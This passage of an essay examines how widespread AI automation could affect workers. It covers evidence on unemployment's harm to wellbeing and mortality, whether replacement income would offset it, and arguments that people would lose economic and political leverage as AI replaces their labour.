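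A better reply is that these unemployed people weren't living the life that critics of work have in mind. Their households had €888 a month on average, compared with €2,974 for the employed, and they were supposed to be looking for jobs, which they rated as the worst activity. Once Knabe and colleagues allowed for income, health and other differences, the gap in life satisfaction fell by half, to about 1.2 points. That is still a large gap, so low income can't be the whole explanation. But unemployed people mostly haven't chosen their situation, and they live among people who expect them to work. Trials that give people money with no conditions come closer to testing what they would do with paid free time. There is also evidence that the worst jobs can be worse for people than unemployment, which an average for all jobs would hide.

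Danaher also has to explain what people would do all day. AI that could do most jobs could probably also take over much of the science, charity and other worthwhile projects that many critics of work imagine people turning to. Danaher's answer is a life of family, friends and games, where "games" broadly means anything people do for its own sake. Games can develop real skill and friendships. Marta, for example, sings in her choir because she likes singing with those people, so a machine that sang better would give her no reason to stop.

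A choir can provide excellence, community and some recognition, three of the four goods that Gheaus and Herzog find in work. It provides much less of the fourth, social contribution. Danaher accepts this, because people would leave relieving suffering and discovering new truths largely to machines. So the proposal suits Marta better than a nurse who wants to be needed. It also depends on everyone getting a fair share of what the machines produce. If the payments stopped, people who had spent twenty years on singing and games would have no work to withhold in protest.

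## The case that the main loss is power, whatever people think of their jobs

If a government stopped paying pensions tomorrow, nurses, lorry drivers and tax officials could refuse to work until it started again. If AI did all their jobs, the government could ignore them. People who think power is the main loss care more about losing this leverage than about whether anyone enjoys working. Marta hates the scanner and Daniel loves the puzzle of translation, but both would lose it if a machine did their work.

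Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this argument in the most detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They worry about humanity as a whole and say little about which people would lose most, but their reasoning also helps answer that question.

### How being needed protects people

Today's economy is mostly people making things for other people. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to labour, a share that has hardly changed in over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. The two figures are connected, since most people have money to spend mainly because somebody pays them to work.

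Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy it because farmers, shippers and baristas, acting mostly out of self-interest, maintain the system that supplies it. None of them has to care about the customer, who only needs money. If AI took the customer's job and nothing replaced the wage, they would have no reason to keep supplying the coffee.

People sometimes influence this system deliberately, by striking, boycotting a company, giving to a cause or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. More often, they influence it without trying, because companies need them as workers and customers. A supermarket stocks bread because people buy it, and no one had to campaign for that. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is much larger than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without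 it.

AI labour would weaken both. A company facing a strike could replace the strikers with AI, and a harmful industry that has trouble recruiting could use AI instead of people. A boycott would cost a company less if consumers accounted for less of its sales. All of this could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and young people may not train for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves them even less able to compete.

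This argument assumes that AI can do nearly every kind of work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated ones. If people kept some large and valuable kind of work, they would also keep some bargaining power, and the argument would be much weaker.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments, which need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. They think this need helps explain why states began educating people and giving them political rights. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies could neglect schools without becoming poorer. If it also had automated police, it wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing an order to fire on a crowd.

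How people feel about their jobs doesn't affect how much leverage they lose. Someone who hated their job loses as much as someone who would have worked unpaid, if their employers needed them equally.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, although the economy around them is rich.

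Suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's total income grows from 100 to 200. People could buy twice as much, but their share of income would have fallen from 100% to 20%. Most companies would do better by building data centres than homes. This is relative disempowerment, and plenty of people might not notice it.

Suppose that people used to spend 30 of their 100 on housing and energy. AI also needs land and electricity. If competition for these raised their prices tenfold, the same homes and heating would cost 300, which is more than everyone's combined income, and the disempowerment would be absolute. If prices only tripled, people would pay 90 and have 110 left for other things, compared with 70 before. Whether a relative loss becomes an absolute one therefore depends a lot on the prices of things AI can't make more of. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a future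 in which entertainment is nearly free but some necessities are hard to get, because companies no longer find it worthwhile to supply them.

Labour's share of output can fall without making workers poorer. Average pay is labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so if the share falls from 60% to 50% while output per worker rises from 100 to 140, pay rises from 60 to 70. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies the share is above the level at which wages would be highest, so technology that reduced it would raise pay. The estimate assumes competitive markets, so pay may not rise if the share falls because companies have gained market power.

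Pay also becomes harder to maintain as labour's share of output approaches zero. If that share fell from 60% to 1%, output per worker would have to rise 60-fold to keep pay the same. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Several years of rising wages would therefore be good news for workers but wouldn't show that the argument was wrong.

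### Who has leverage to lose

Disliking a job doesn't reduce the leverage it gives, but some people have much more leverage than others to begin with. An employer gives way to a worker who is expensive to replace. Daniel's firm might need three months to find another translator who understands contract law, while the warehouse could replace Marta within a week. As an individual, Daniel probably has more bargaining power to lose than Marta does. Marta may do better as part of a group, since a walkout by every order picker in the country would stop deliveries overnight.

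Many workers may have little power left to lose. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, deliberate policy decisions have left typical American workers in a very weak position against employers, and technology has had little to do with it. If so, better policy could give workers some of that power back, but probably only while employers still need them, since a strike that costs the company nothing gives a union little leverage.

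People who own a lot of capital, such as companies, data centres and shares, could gain power, at least at first. L Rudolf L, in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, points out that it is surprisingly hard to buy talent today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, had much more funding than SpaceX for most of its history and still fell far behind. Once companies can copy an AI that is a brilliant researcher as often as they like, anyone with enough money can have one. People who are rich when that happens could keep their advantage permanently, because nobody could overtake them through talent and hard work.

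Retired people, children and many disabled people have no job to lose, so they would lose little leverage of their own. But they benefit from other people's leverage. The government has reason to fund Marta's grandson's school because it will need skilled workers. A pensioner may rely on a daughter's wages, or on a government that can't risk angering working voters. They could lose these protections if AI replaced workers.

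People in countries without AI companies may be in the worst position. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machinery and know-how that make their underused workers more productive, and that full automation would end this. Their governments would also have few AI profits to tax. L Rudolf L thinks rich countries would struggle to extend a basic income to foreigners and would admit fewer immigrants once they no longer needed them for work. A garment worker in Bangladesh could lose their job to an automated factory in Texas and have no vote on how the factory's taxes are spent.

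| Group | Main leverage now | What full automation would do to it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage earners where AI companies pay tax | Quitting, striking, spending wages | Remove most of it | A vote, savings, a claim on AI revenue |
| Large owners of capital | Investing, hiring, lobbying | Increase it at first | Their property, if governments protect it |
| People already outside paid work | A vote, support from working relatives | Weaken the support | A vote, pensions and benefits |
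| Wage earners where there are no AI companies | Quitting, striking, attracting employers with low wages | Remove most of it | A claim on a government with little AI revenue |

The loss of power would therefore be unequal, but it wouldn't depend on whether people like their jobs. The differences would shrink only if owners eventually lost control too. Kulveit and colleagues think they could, because markets might become too fast and complicated for any human to follow. Their critics mainly dispute that this would happen.

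### Whether people could own or tax AI instead

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that humanity as a whole would lose economic power, because the income from AI has to go to somebody. If AI systems don't earn wages, all of it goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, competition between them could push their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them, leaving them little to spend. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax it at over 50% and give the money to people.

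Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own enough capital to benefit, and so expects power to become concentrated among some humans. This is a serious objection to the claim that everyone would end up powerless. But Marta would still be one of the people losing power, and this concentration would make the harm more unequal.

One remedy Davidson suggests is to spread the capital around. The government would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the return each year. Someone with $500,000 earning 4%, for example, would get $20,000 a year. Unlike a basic income, which a government has to keep funding, these investments would keep paying a return without further redistribution.

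In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit objected that people own property only as long as the state enforces their rights, so they would depend on the state more than before. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more, since property already depends on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. That seems right, since wages are a fallback when other income fails, and even a generous grant of capital wouldn't replace them if someone took the capital away.

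Taxing AI to pay people an income has a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would make people depend on the state for money just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic because people could still elect representatives and regulate AI. But votes give people less power if officials can ignore the result without facing a strike or a tax revolt. L Rudolf L also notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

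Davidson thinks people will understand the problem better as it develops and can deal with it then, with help from AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) instead argues for passing AI taxes in advance, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early seems wiser for wage earners, because they can put the most pressure on governments while employers still need them.

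It may also be hard to own the companies that grow most. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues that most of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new companies, while ordinary index funds mainly hold established ones. Until recently, most Americans couldn't invest directly in the leading AI start-ups, but that is changing. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, listed its shares in November 2026 and set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Index funds and workplace pension plans could soon hold the shares too (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026). But the company was already huge when it listed, and people without savings can't buy shares.

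### What happened to the aristocracy

Europe's landowning aristocracy had most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began. It was ideally placed to fund the factories and railways, yet it lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. Land had been the main source of wealth, but industrialists who started with much less got far higher returns from factories. Millidge takes this as evidence that owning today's capital won't keep people in control, because the kind of capital that matters can change.

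Matthew Barnett, commenting on Millidge's essay, agrees that humanity will probably lose its dominance but draws a more optimistic lesson from the same history. Many individual aristocrats benefited from industry even as their class declined, and some became industrialists. A smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth more than the old share, so people could lose relative power to AI without being worse off. Barnett adds that sophisticated AI systems may deserve moral concern, in which case sharing control with them might not be bad.

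Barnett is right that losing relative power doesn't have to make anyone poorer. Others in the same discussion pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. But that average leaves out many families. Revolutions and land reform ruined aristocrats in many countries, and the nobles who come to mind today are mostly the ones whose families kept their money. The French and British aristocracies both lost power, but their members fared very differently.

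The comparison also works much better for some people than for others. An aristocrat who lost influence still had land to sell or rent to an industrialist. Marta and Daniel mainly have their labour to sell, and that labour would lose its value. They could share in the growth only if somebody gave them a share or they had saved enough beforehand.

One critic replied to the moral point that people can always avoid disappointment by deciding to approve of whoever takes over. Whether those in charge will care about us matters more. If they do, relative disempowerment could be quite comfortable, and the question becomes what it is like to depend on their goodwill.

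### People who already depend on a provider

Some people, such as financially dependent spouses, already live comfortably on money that someone else controls. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that having their own money enables women to leave unhappy marriages but doesn't make women who are satisfied with their marriages more likely to divorce. This fits the comparison of bargaining power to insurance.

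Dependence can also be unpleasant while the money is still coming in. Chan and colleagues report that married men felt more psychological discomfort when they depended entirely on their partner's income than when the two contributed about equally. Some of this discomfort may come from lost standing rather than lost power, because many people expect husbands to earn.

The financial risk is clearest when a marriage ends late in life. In *The Economic Consequences of Gray Divorce for Women and Men*, Lin and Brown (2022) used data on older Americans from 2004 to 2014 to study those who divorced after age 50. Women's standard of living fell by 45% and men's by 21%, and both lost about half of their wealth. Women's losses lasted until they found a new partner, which made up for nearly all of the drop, but few women or men moved in with someone new.

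These figures cover everyone who divorced, including women with good careers, so they don't measure the effect of dependence alone. Two households also cost more to run than one, which hurts both partners. But dependence probably explains much of the difference between women and men. *When Marriage Ends*, a study of older people in Israel, attributes women's larger losses partly to lower earnings and careers interrupted by raising children. It also mentions that young children usually stay with their mothers after a divorce, though that should matter less after 50.

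*Gender Differences in the Consequences of Divorce* (2018) found a similar pattern among divorcing couples more generally. Women's household income, adjusted for household size, fell by about 40% in the year of the divorce, while their former husbands' rose by about 5%. Women's risk of poverty rose from about 7% to almost 45%. Their incomes partly recovered, and the gap with men narrowed from more than €11,000 a year to about €6,500. Some of these women presumably recovered by working more. If AI had taken over most jobs, people who lost their provider wouldn't have that option. A citizen also can't replace a government as easily as a divorced person can find a new partner.

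Marriage is an imperfect comparison, because spouses usually care about each other and have legal claims on shared property. The Gulf states are closer to the situation Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. They are rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue and less on taxing their citizens. According to Chan and colleagues, most of them employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector in 2001, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%.

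Those jobs came with high pay, security and light workloads, and people seem to have liked them. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. Many young Gulf citizens preferred to stay unemployed and wait for a government job rather than take a private one. Measures of wellbeing at that point would have given little reason to worry about dependence.

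Oil prices then fell sharply in 2014. Governments tried to move citizens into private companies, but many citizens wanted more pay than those companies offered, and some lacked the skills. When governments also cut subsidies on necessities, people protested, and the authorities often responded with more repression and tighter limits on civic life. Most of these citizens had jobs, so they had kept their status and daily routine, but they had no way to make the government keep its side of the arrangement.

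However, the Gulf governments cut back because they were short of money, and a government with a booming AI industry might never run short. It could go on paying generously for decades. But its citizens would then depend entirely on its willingness to pay, whereas the fall in oil prices mainly tested governments' ability to pay.

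## Whether unemployment hurts through lost money or lost work

Even if a government never stopped paying people, it would replace only their wages. Large enough payments could prevent most of the harm of losing a job if that harm comes mainly from poverty. But if it comes mainly from losing the work itself, Daniel could get his full salary for life and still be much worse off.

### A village without work

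Nearly everyone in the Austrian village of Marienthal depended on one textile factory, which shut down during the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied how the closure affected the villagers and published the results in 1933. They kept a file on every family, asked people to write down what they did all day, checked how many books the library lent and timed people walking down the main street.

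The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed fewer books. Men walked slowly, stopped often and struggled to say what they had done between meals. Women had less trouble filling the day because they still had homes to run. The original study called this free time a "tragic gift", a phrase quoted in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023).

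Jahoda later built the theory of latent functions on these observations. Schools and then employers set people's timetables, so many people can't organise their own day when the timetable disappears. Colleagues give them a social life beyond the family. Almost any job lets them feel useful and earns them more respect than unemployment does. Jahoda also thought that people tend to be idle unless somebody sets them goals. Hobbies and volunteering can supply some of these things, but she thought only employment supplies enough of them, regularly enough, to keep people well.

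The psychologist David Fryer disagreed. He thought the main damage comes from lack of money, which limits what people can do and stops them planning for the future. On this view, the men of Marienthal may have drifted through the day because they couldn't afford to do much and didn't know what the next month would bring.

Marienthal can't settle the argument because the villagers lost their wages and their work at the same time. A generous replacement income would remove most of the harm if Fryer was right and people could rely on the money, but would leave most of it if Jahoda was right.

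### Testing the two theories together

Creed and Macintyre compared the theories directly among unemployed people in Australia. Chan and colleagues report that financial strain, meaning how hard people found it to manage on their money, best predicted their wellbeing. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and activity didn't. So each theory explained something the other missed. But Creed and Macintyre questioned people only once, so they couldn't tell whether strain made people miserable or miserable people found it harder to manage.

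Paul and colleagues combined 106 studies from 1980 to 2019, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. The first column below shows how much more of each thing employed people reported than unemployed people did. The second shows how many SDs better mental health was for each additional SD of that thing, with the other five held constant. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how much each thing contributes to the gap in mental health between employed and unemployed people.

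| What a job supplies | Gap between employed and unemployed (SD) | Link with mental health | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Money matters more than any single latent function, but it makes up slightly less than a third of the total. This is closer to Jahoda's view than to Fryer's, although Paul and colleagues think Jahoda was too optimistic about how well modern welfare states protect people from the effects of poverty. The calculation is only a rough guide, because depressed people may see their days as emptier and their finances as worse than other people would, and because all six items together explain only 19% of the variation in mental health.

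Retired people are a problem for Jahoda's theory. Paul and colleagues found that they had about as little access to the latent functions of work as unemployed people did. Yet retiring didn't seem to harm wellbeing in the way that losing a job did when Monsivais, Martin and colleagues followed workers in a national survey for *Job-loss and weight gain in British adults* (2015). Psychological wellbeing fell by about 3 points on a 36-point scale among the 53 people who lost their jobs, but didn't fall among the 75 who retired. Both groups were small.

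The table suggests an explanation. Retired people most lacked social contact and activity, which are only weakly related to mental health once the other items are taken into account. They had nearly as much status as workers and were much better off financially than the unemployed. They also lacked collective purpose, but perhaps people need less of it once they no longer expect to have a job.

Homemakers didn't differ significantly from employed people on any of the latent functions, which also makes it harder to argue that only employment can supply them. Paul and colleagues suggest that many modern homemakers are on leave from a job and still feel attached to it. That may be true, but few studies have covered homemakers, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from zero to fairly large.

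### How large the harm is and whether unemployment causes it

A 2009 meta-analysis of more than 300 studies by Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser found that unemployed people scored, on average, about half a standard deviation worse on mental health than employed people. Among the unemployed, 34% had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. The products in the table add up to nearly the same gap.

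Some of this gap could exist even if unemployment did no harm. Paul (2005), in *The negative mental health effect of unemployment*, explains that people with poor mental health may lose their jobs sooner and take longer to find new ones, which he calls a selection effect. Following the same people over time helps researchers account for this, because they can see how people felt before losing their jobs. Studying plant closures helps more, because a factory that closes lays off healthy and unhealthy workers alike.

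*Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) uses Danish national records to study displacement, which means losing a job because the employer no longer needs the work done by a person. The study covers men aged 20 to 60 with steady full-time jobs in private firms. It compares 33,070 men who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002 with about 630,000 records of men whose workplaces stayed open.

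Closures are not completely random. Small, young firms fail more often, for example, and their employees may differ from other workers. Browning and Heinesen therefore estimated each man's probability of displacement, p, from 56 characteristics, including his age, education, earnings, industry and past hospital stays. They then gave each man in the comparison group a weight:

weight = p / (1 − p)

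In the comparison group, a man with a 20% chance of displacement got a weight of 0.25, and a man with a 5% chance got about 0.05. This weighting made the group resemble the displaced men, because the men most like them counted for more.

In this working paper, displaced men were 84% more likely to die in the year of the closure. Their risk was 36% higher over the next four years, 17% higher over ten years and 10% higher over twenty. Chan and colleagues cite the published version, which puts the increase at 79% in the first year and 11% after twenty years. The twenty-year figure covers the whole period, not the twentieth year alone. It still suggests that job loss did more than bring forward deaths that would have happened a few years later anyway.

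These are large increases in a small risk. About 1.4% of the displaced men died within four years, so a 36% increase means three to four extra deaths per thousand men. The causes included heart and circulatory disease, suicide, alcohol-related disease and traffic accidents. Deaths from cancer didn't increase, which makes it less likely that the displaced men were already in worse health before they lost their jobs.

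Other countries show a similar pattern. In Pennsylvania, *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers rose by 50–100% in the year after they lost their jobs. Twenty years later, their yearly risk of death was still 10–15% higher. If that continued, a man displaced at 40 would lose 12 to 18 months of life. In Sweden, *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009) found that men's mortality rose by 44% in the four years after their workplaces closed.

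Not every closure study finds harm. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a systematic review, includes a study by Salm of 6,867 older Americans in which losing a job to a business closure had no effect on depressive symptoms. In a Belgian survey in the same review, depression rose when people came under financial strain but not when they became unemployed. Fryer's theory would predict the Belgian result.

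The mortality studies are good evidence that losing a job can cause serious harm, but they can't show whether the harm comes from losing money or losing work. A man who drinks himself to death after a factory closes may have lost his savings, his workmates and his sense of purpose. Displaced workers often earn less for many years. According to VATT's *Study*, a summary of Finnish research by a government economic institute, their earnings never caught up with those of similar workers, even if they found new jobs.

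### Before the job ends and after a new one begins

The harm can start before a person loses their job. In *Job Loss and Mental Health*, Bargain, Hérault and Nettle (2026) studied 4,251 redundancies in an Australian survey from 2001 to 2022. They scored mental health from 0 to 100 and compared each person's scores at different times. Scores were already 0.8 points lower a year before the redundancy and 2.1 points lower in the final three months.

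Mental health fell even among people who had told the survey they had zero chance of losing their job, so fear of losing it doesn't seem to fully explain the decline. Expecting the redundancy also didn't make it easier to bear afterwards. Bargain and colleagues suspect that working conditions were getting worse, with shorter hours, frozen pay or conflict, but they had no workplace data to check this.

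Among people who found work after the redundancy, scores were about 1.5 points below normal in the first three months and back to normal within nine. Among people still out of work after a year, scores were 3.0 to 3.4 points below normal, or about 0.2 SD, and showed little sign of recovering. Bargain and colleagues adjusted for changes in household income, so lower income alone probably doesn't explain the drop, though the adjustment may miss debts and worries about money.

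Recovery after finding a new job doesn't show that the job cured the harm, because people who feel better may also find work sooner. Bargain and colleagues warn that their results don't prove cause and effect. A new job also restores pay and work together, so recovery is consistent with harm from either lost money or lost work. Some of the harm may last, since Chan and colleagues cite German research in which the effects of unemployment persisted for at least five years after people went back to work. If AI had taken most jobs, many people would not get the chance to recover this way.

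Stress hormone measurements also suggest that stress arises before the job ends. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022), in *Unemployment and hair cortisol as a biomarker of chronic stress*, studied German workers who had registered as jobseekers because they were at risk of losing their jobs. Hair grows about a centimetre a month and stores cortisol, a hormone that the body releases under stress, so three centimetres of hair record roughly three months of cortisol levels.

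Cortisol was highest at the start, when everyone still had a job but didn't know how long it would last. It then fell by about the same amount, on average, among people who became unemployed and people who stayed in work. Lawes and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty was more stressful than unemployment. Among people who had been out of work for four to six months, cortisol rose more in those who doubted they would find another job than in those who were confident they would.

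These results fit Fryer's idea that people suffer when they can't plan. They don't show that unemployment is harmless, because the comparison group had been through the same worrying months and most of the unemployed soon found new jobs. Even so, a worker who spends five years wondering whether AI will take their job could suffer a good deal without ever losing it.

### When benefits matched the old wage

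The best way to separate the effects of lost money from those of lost work would be to take away people's jobs but leave their incomes alone. Something close to this happened in the United States early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the federal government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits in 2020. Many laid-off low-paid workers received more in benefits than they had earned.

*COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion* (Schneider, Harknett and Gailliot, 2024) surveyed 15,219 people who worked, or had recently worked, for 136 large shops, restaurants and similar companies. It compared people who had lost their jobs with people still working for the same company. The table shows the differences. Higher numbers mean worse outcomes, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

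| People without a job | Poor sleep (1–4) | Unhappiness (1–3) | Distress (0–24) | Poor health (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits above old pay | −0.19* | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Benefits equal to old pay | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Benefits below old pay | 0.12* | 0.14* | 1.06* | 0.09 |
| No benefits | 0.29* | 0.30* | 1.54* | 0.19* |

People whose benefits at least matched their old pay did about as well as people who still had jobs, and those who got more than their old pay slept better. People with lower benefits were less happy and more distressed, and people with none did worst. This is the strongest evidence for Fryer's side.

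People with benefits equal to their old pay scored 0.71 points (roughly 0.15 SD) higher for distress than people still in work. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was two thirds as large as the difference for people with lower benefits, so there may have been a real effect that the survey was too small to detect. Their happiness, however, was almost the same as that of people still in work.

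Whether applicants had received money depended partly on the luck of timing, which makes the comparison more convincing. States processed claims at very different speeds. By the time of the survey, 78% of applicants in Minnesota had received benefits, compared with 17% in Oklahoma. Schneider and colleagues also found that people still waiting to hear about their claims slept worse and were less happy than people who had received benefits.

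But 2020 was an unusual year to be out of work. People who kept their jobs in shops and restaurants risked infection, so the comparison group was under strain too. Job losses were so widespread that few people could have seen theirs as a personal failure. Many also expected to go back after a few paid months at home. Schneider and colleagues describe interviews in which some Canadians called their layoff a "forced vacation". They also describe British and Swedish research in which permanent job losses harmed mental health but temporary layoffs did not.

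### Savings, safety nets and money worries

Safety nets also seem to matter outside a pandemic. Riumallo-Herl and colleagues compared people aged 50 to 64 in the United States and 13 European countries. *Austerity and health* reports that job loss, particularly from a firm closing, was associated with a 28% rise in depressive symptoms in the United States and an 8% rise in Europe. *Wealth and depression* reports that Americans with little or no wealth suffered more than wealthier Americans, while wealth made no significant difference in Europe.

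More generous benefits in Europe would explain both results, because people who can rely on benefits need savings less. But the United States and Europe differ in many other ways. For example, many Americans get health insurance through their employer, and some Europeans in their early sixties may have been able to treat losing a job as early retirement.

A separate American study is consistent with this. The review *Wealth and depression* reports that Gallo and colleagues compared people who had lost their jobs with people who hadn't, four and six years later. Those who had lost their jobs had significantly more depressive symptoms among people with below-median wealth, not counting their homes, but there was no significant difference among people above the median. However, another study in the review found no relation between wealth and depression after a job loss.

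Many researchers instead estimate money's share of the harm with statistics. They measure how much life satisfaction falls when people become unemployed, and then see how much of the fall remains after adjusting for money:

money's share = 1 − (fall after adjusting for money / fall before adjusting)

The answer depends heavily on how studies measure financial loss. Shen and Kogan (2020), in *Job Loss or Income Loss*, review German research that used income and attributed less than 25% of the psychological harm to money. They also cite studies in which people's own sense of their present and future finances explained 50–90% of the harm. Measuring income can miss debts, dependants and the prospect of running out of savings. But asking people whether they are struggling probably exaggerates money's share, because people who feel hopeless may also be gloomier about their finances. The true share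 could easily lie between these estimates.

### Who is hurt more

The Danish and Pennsylvanian mortality results are for men with steady jobs. Those men probably had more to lose than people who had spent years moving between short contracts, and the results may not apply to women.

Shen and Kogan report that earlier researchers generally found that unemployment hurts men more than women. VATT says that the rise in mortality was particularly large when the displaced worker was a man. Men's job losses also affected their partners. For every 10,000 displaced men, there were 27 extra deaths over five years among the men and their partners combined.

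In the Australian results, whether men or women fared worse depended on the time since redundancy. In the first three months, women's mental health was 3.0 points (about 0.18 SD) below normal and men's was 1.3 points (about 0.08 SD) below. By the last quarter of the year, the drop was 1.1 points for men and 0.6 for women, and the women's drop was no longer statistically significant. Finding a new job was more closely linked to recovery among men than among women.

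Losing a job may harm women in ways that mood surveys don't measure. Among middle-aged and older people in Norfolk, England, Monsivais and colleagues found that women who lost their jobs gained 0.70 kg a year, compared with 0.49 kg for women who stayed in work. The difference is small, and changes in diet, exercise and smoking didn't explain it. Men's weight gain didn't depend on whether they kept their jobs.

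Age seems to affect both how much unemployment hurts and how long the harm lasts. Earlier studies reviewed by Shen and Kogan found a larger drop in wellbeing among middle-aged people than among the young or old. Chan and colleagues report that the lasting effects may be particularly severe for people who were unemployed when young. Someone in his mid-forties, like Daniel, may therefore feel worse than a 20-year-old in the year he loses his job, while the 20-year-old may feel the effects for longer. The evidence shows the direction of these differences more clearly than their size.

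The clearest estimates by migration status come from Shen and Kogan's own study of men in the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2015. On a seven-point scale, unemployment lowered life satisfaction by 0.24 points among UK-born men and by 0.34 points among immigrants, though that difference wasn't statistically significant when Shen and Kogan analysed everyone together. Adjusting for income and money worries reduced the drop to 0.13 points for UK-born men but only to 0.32 for immigrants. By the formula above, money accounted for about 45% of the harm to UK-born men and about 5% of the harm to immigrants.

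At the same level of income and money worries, unemployment hurt immigrants significantly more, by about 0.12 points. The extra harm mainly affected men from outside the EU who had arrived within the past ten years. Many of them needed a job to stay in the country legally. Jahoda's list doesn't include the right to stay, and a replacement income wouldn't provide it. Shen and Kogan also suggest that work is the main way many immigrants meet people outside their own community, and often the reason they moved.

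### How much harm would remain at full pay

None of these studies followed people who lost their jobs permanently and kept their full income for years. The American workers of 2020 came closest, and their remaining harm was between zero and about 0.15 SD. But they had been out of work for months at most, and many thought their jobs would come back.

For people who lost their jobs for good while most others kept theirs, more harm would probably remain. Paul and colleagues' results suggest that money accounts for slightly less than a third of the gap in mental health, and Shen and Kogan's imply that it accounts for a little under half of the fall in life satisfaction for British-born men. If either share applied to Paul and Moser's gap of half an SD, full pay would leave between 0.28 and 0.35 SD. Layard and De Neve give a similar benchmark, with unemployment lowering life satisfaction by about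 0.3 SD even when income stays the same. These studies measure different things, and most can't fully separate cause from selection, so their agreement is partly luck. Still, it seems reasonable to expect full pay to leave at least half of the average harm in place. Chan and colleagues similarly call basic income valuable but highly insufficient.

Much would depend on whether people trusted the payments to continue. The extra $600 a week in 2020 expired within months, and Schneider and colleagues found that benefits protected people less after that. If Fryer was right that people need to be able to plan, a payment that a government might cut next year would replace this month's wage but not the security of a steady job. A guaranteed income for life would do more good than the same amount if it had to be renewed each year.

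Full pay would also help some people much more than others. An American with no savings would probably gain the most. It would do much less for Daniel, whose friends are all at the firm, and least of all for an immigrant who has to leave the country if they lose their job.

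## Whether losing a bad job hurts less than losing a good one

Even with full pay, Daniel would lose his colleagues and his puzzles. Marta would miss her colleagues too, but she would also be rid of the night shift and the scanner, so we might expect her to lose less than he does, or even to gain. Researchers have found that some jobs are worse for people's mental health than having no job, but those studies mostly looked at people who have or take bad jobs, so they don't settle how losing one would affect Marta.

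Three questions are easy to confuse here. Are people in bad jobs worse off than unemployed people? Does it help an unemployed person to take a bad job? And does losing a bad job do less harm than losing a good one? Only the last is about what would happen to Marta and Daniel, and it has the least evidence. The answers to the others can mislead, because the harm depends on where each person ends up:

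harm of losing a job = wellbeing in the job − wellbeing afterwards

Losing a bad job can hurt more than losing a good one even if people in bad jobs have lower wellbeing than the average unemployed person, because that average includes people who used to have good jobs. In an invented example, people in good jobs score 75 out of 100 for wellbeing, people in bad jobs score 63 and unemployed people average 65. If unemployed people who used to have good jobs score 72, because they have savings and good prospects, and those who used to have bad jobs score 58, then losing a good job lowers wellbeing by 3 points and losing a bad one lowers it by 5. Comparing both groups of workers with the overall unemployed average would wrongly suggest a loss of 10 points for good jobs and a gain of 2 for bad ones.

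### What makes a job bad

Researchers usually measure job quality by asking workers about control, demands, security and pay. *Psychosocial job quality, mental health, and subjective wellbeing*, a study of working men in Australia, scored the four separately and found that security had the strongest link with both wellbeing and mental health. One extra point for security went with about 3.1 more points on a wellbeing index, compared with about 1.25 for control or fair pay and 0.25 for demands.

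If security matters that much, AI could turn a good job into a bad one without changing any of its tasks. Once Daniel hears that his firm is testing a translation system, his job is worse, even though he has the same contracts to translate and the same colleagues. When he loses it, the loss may hurt less than it would have before he heard about the test.

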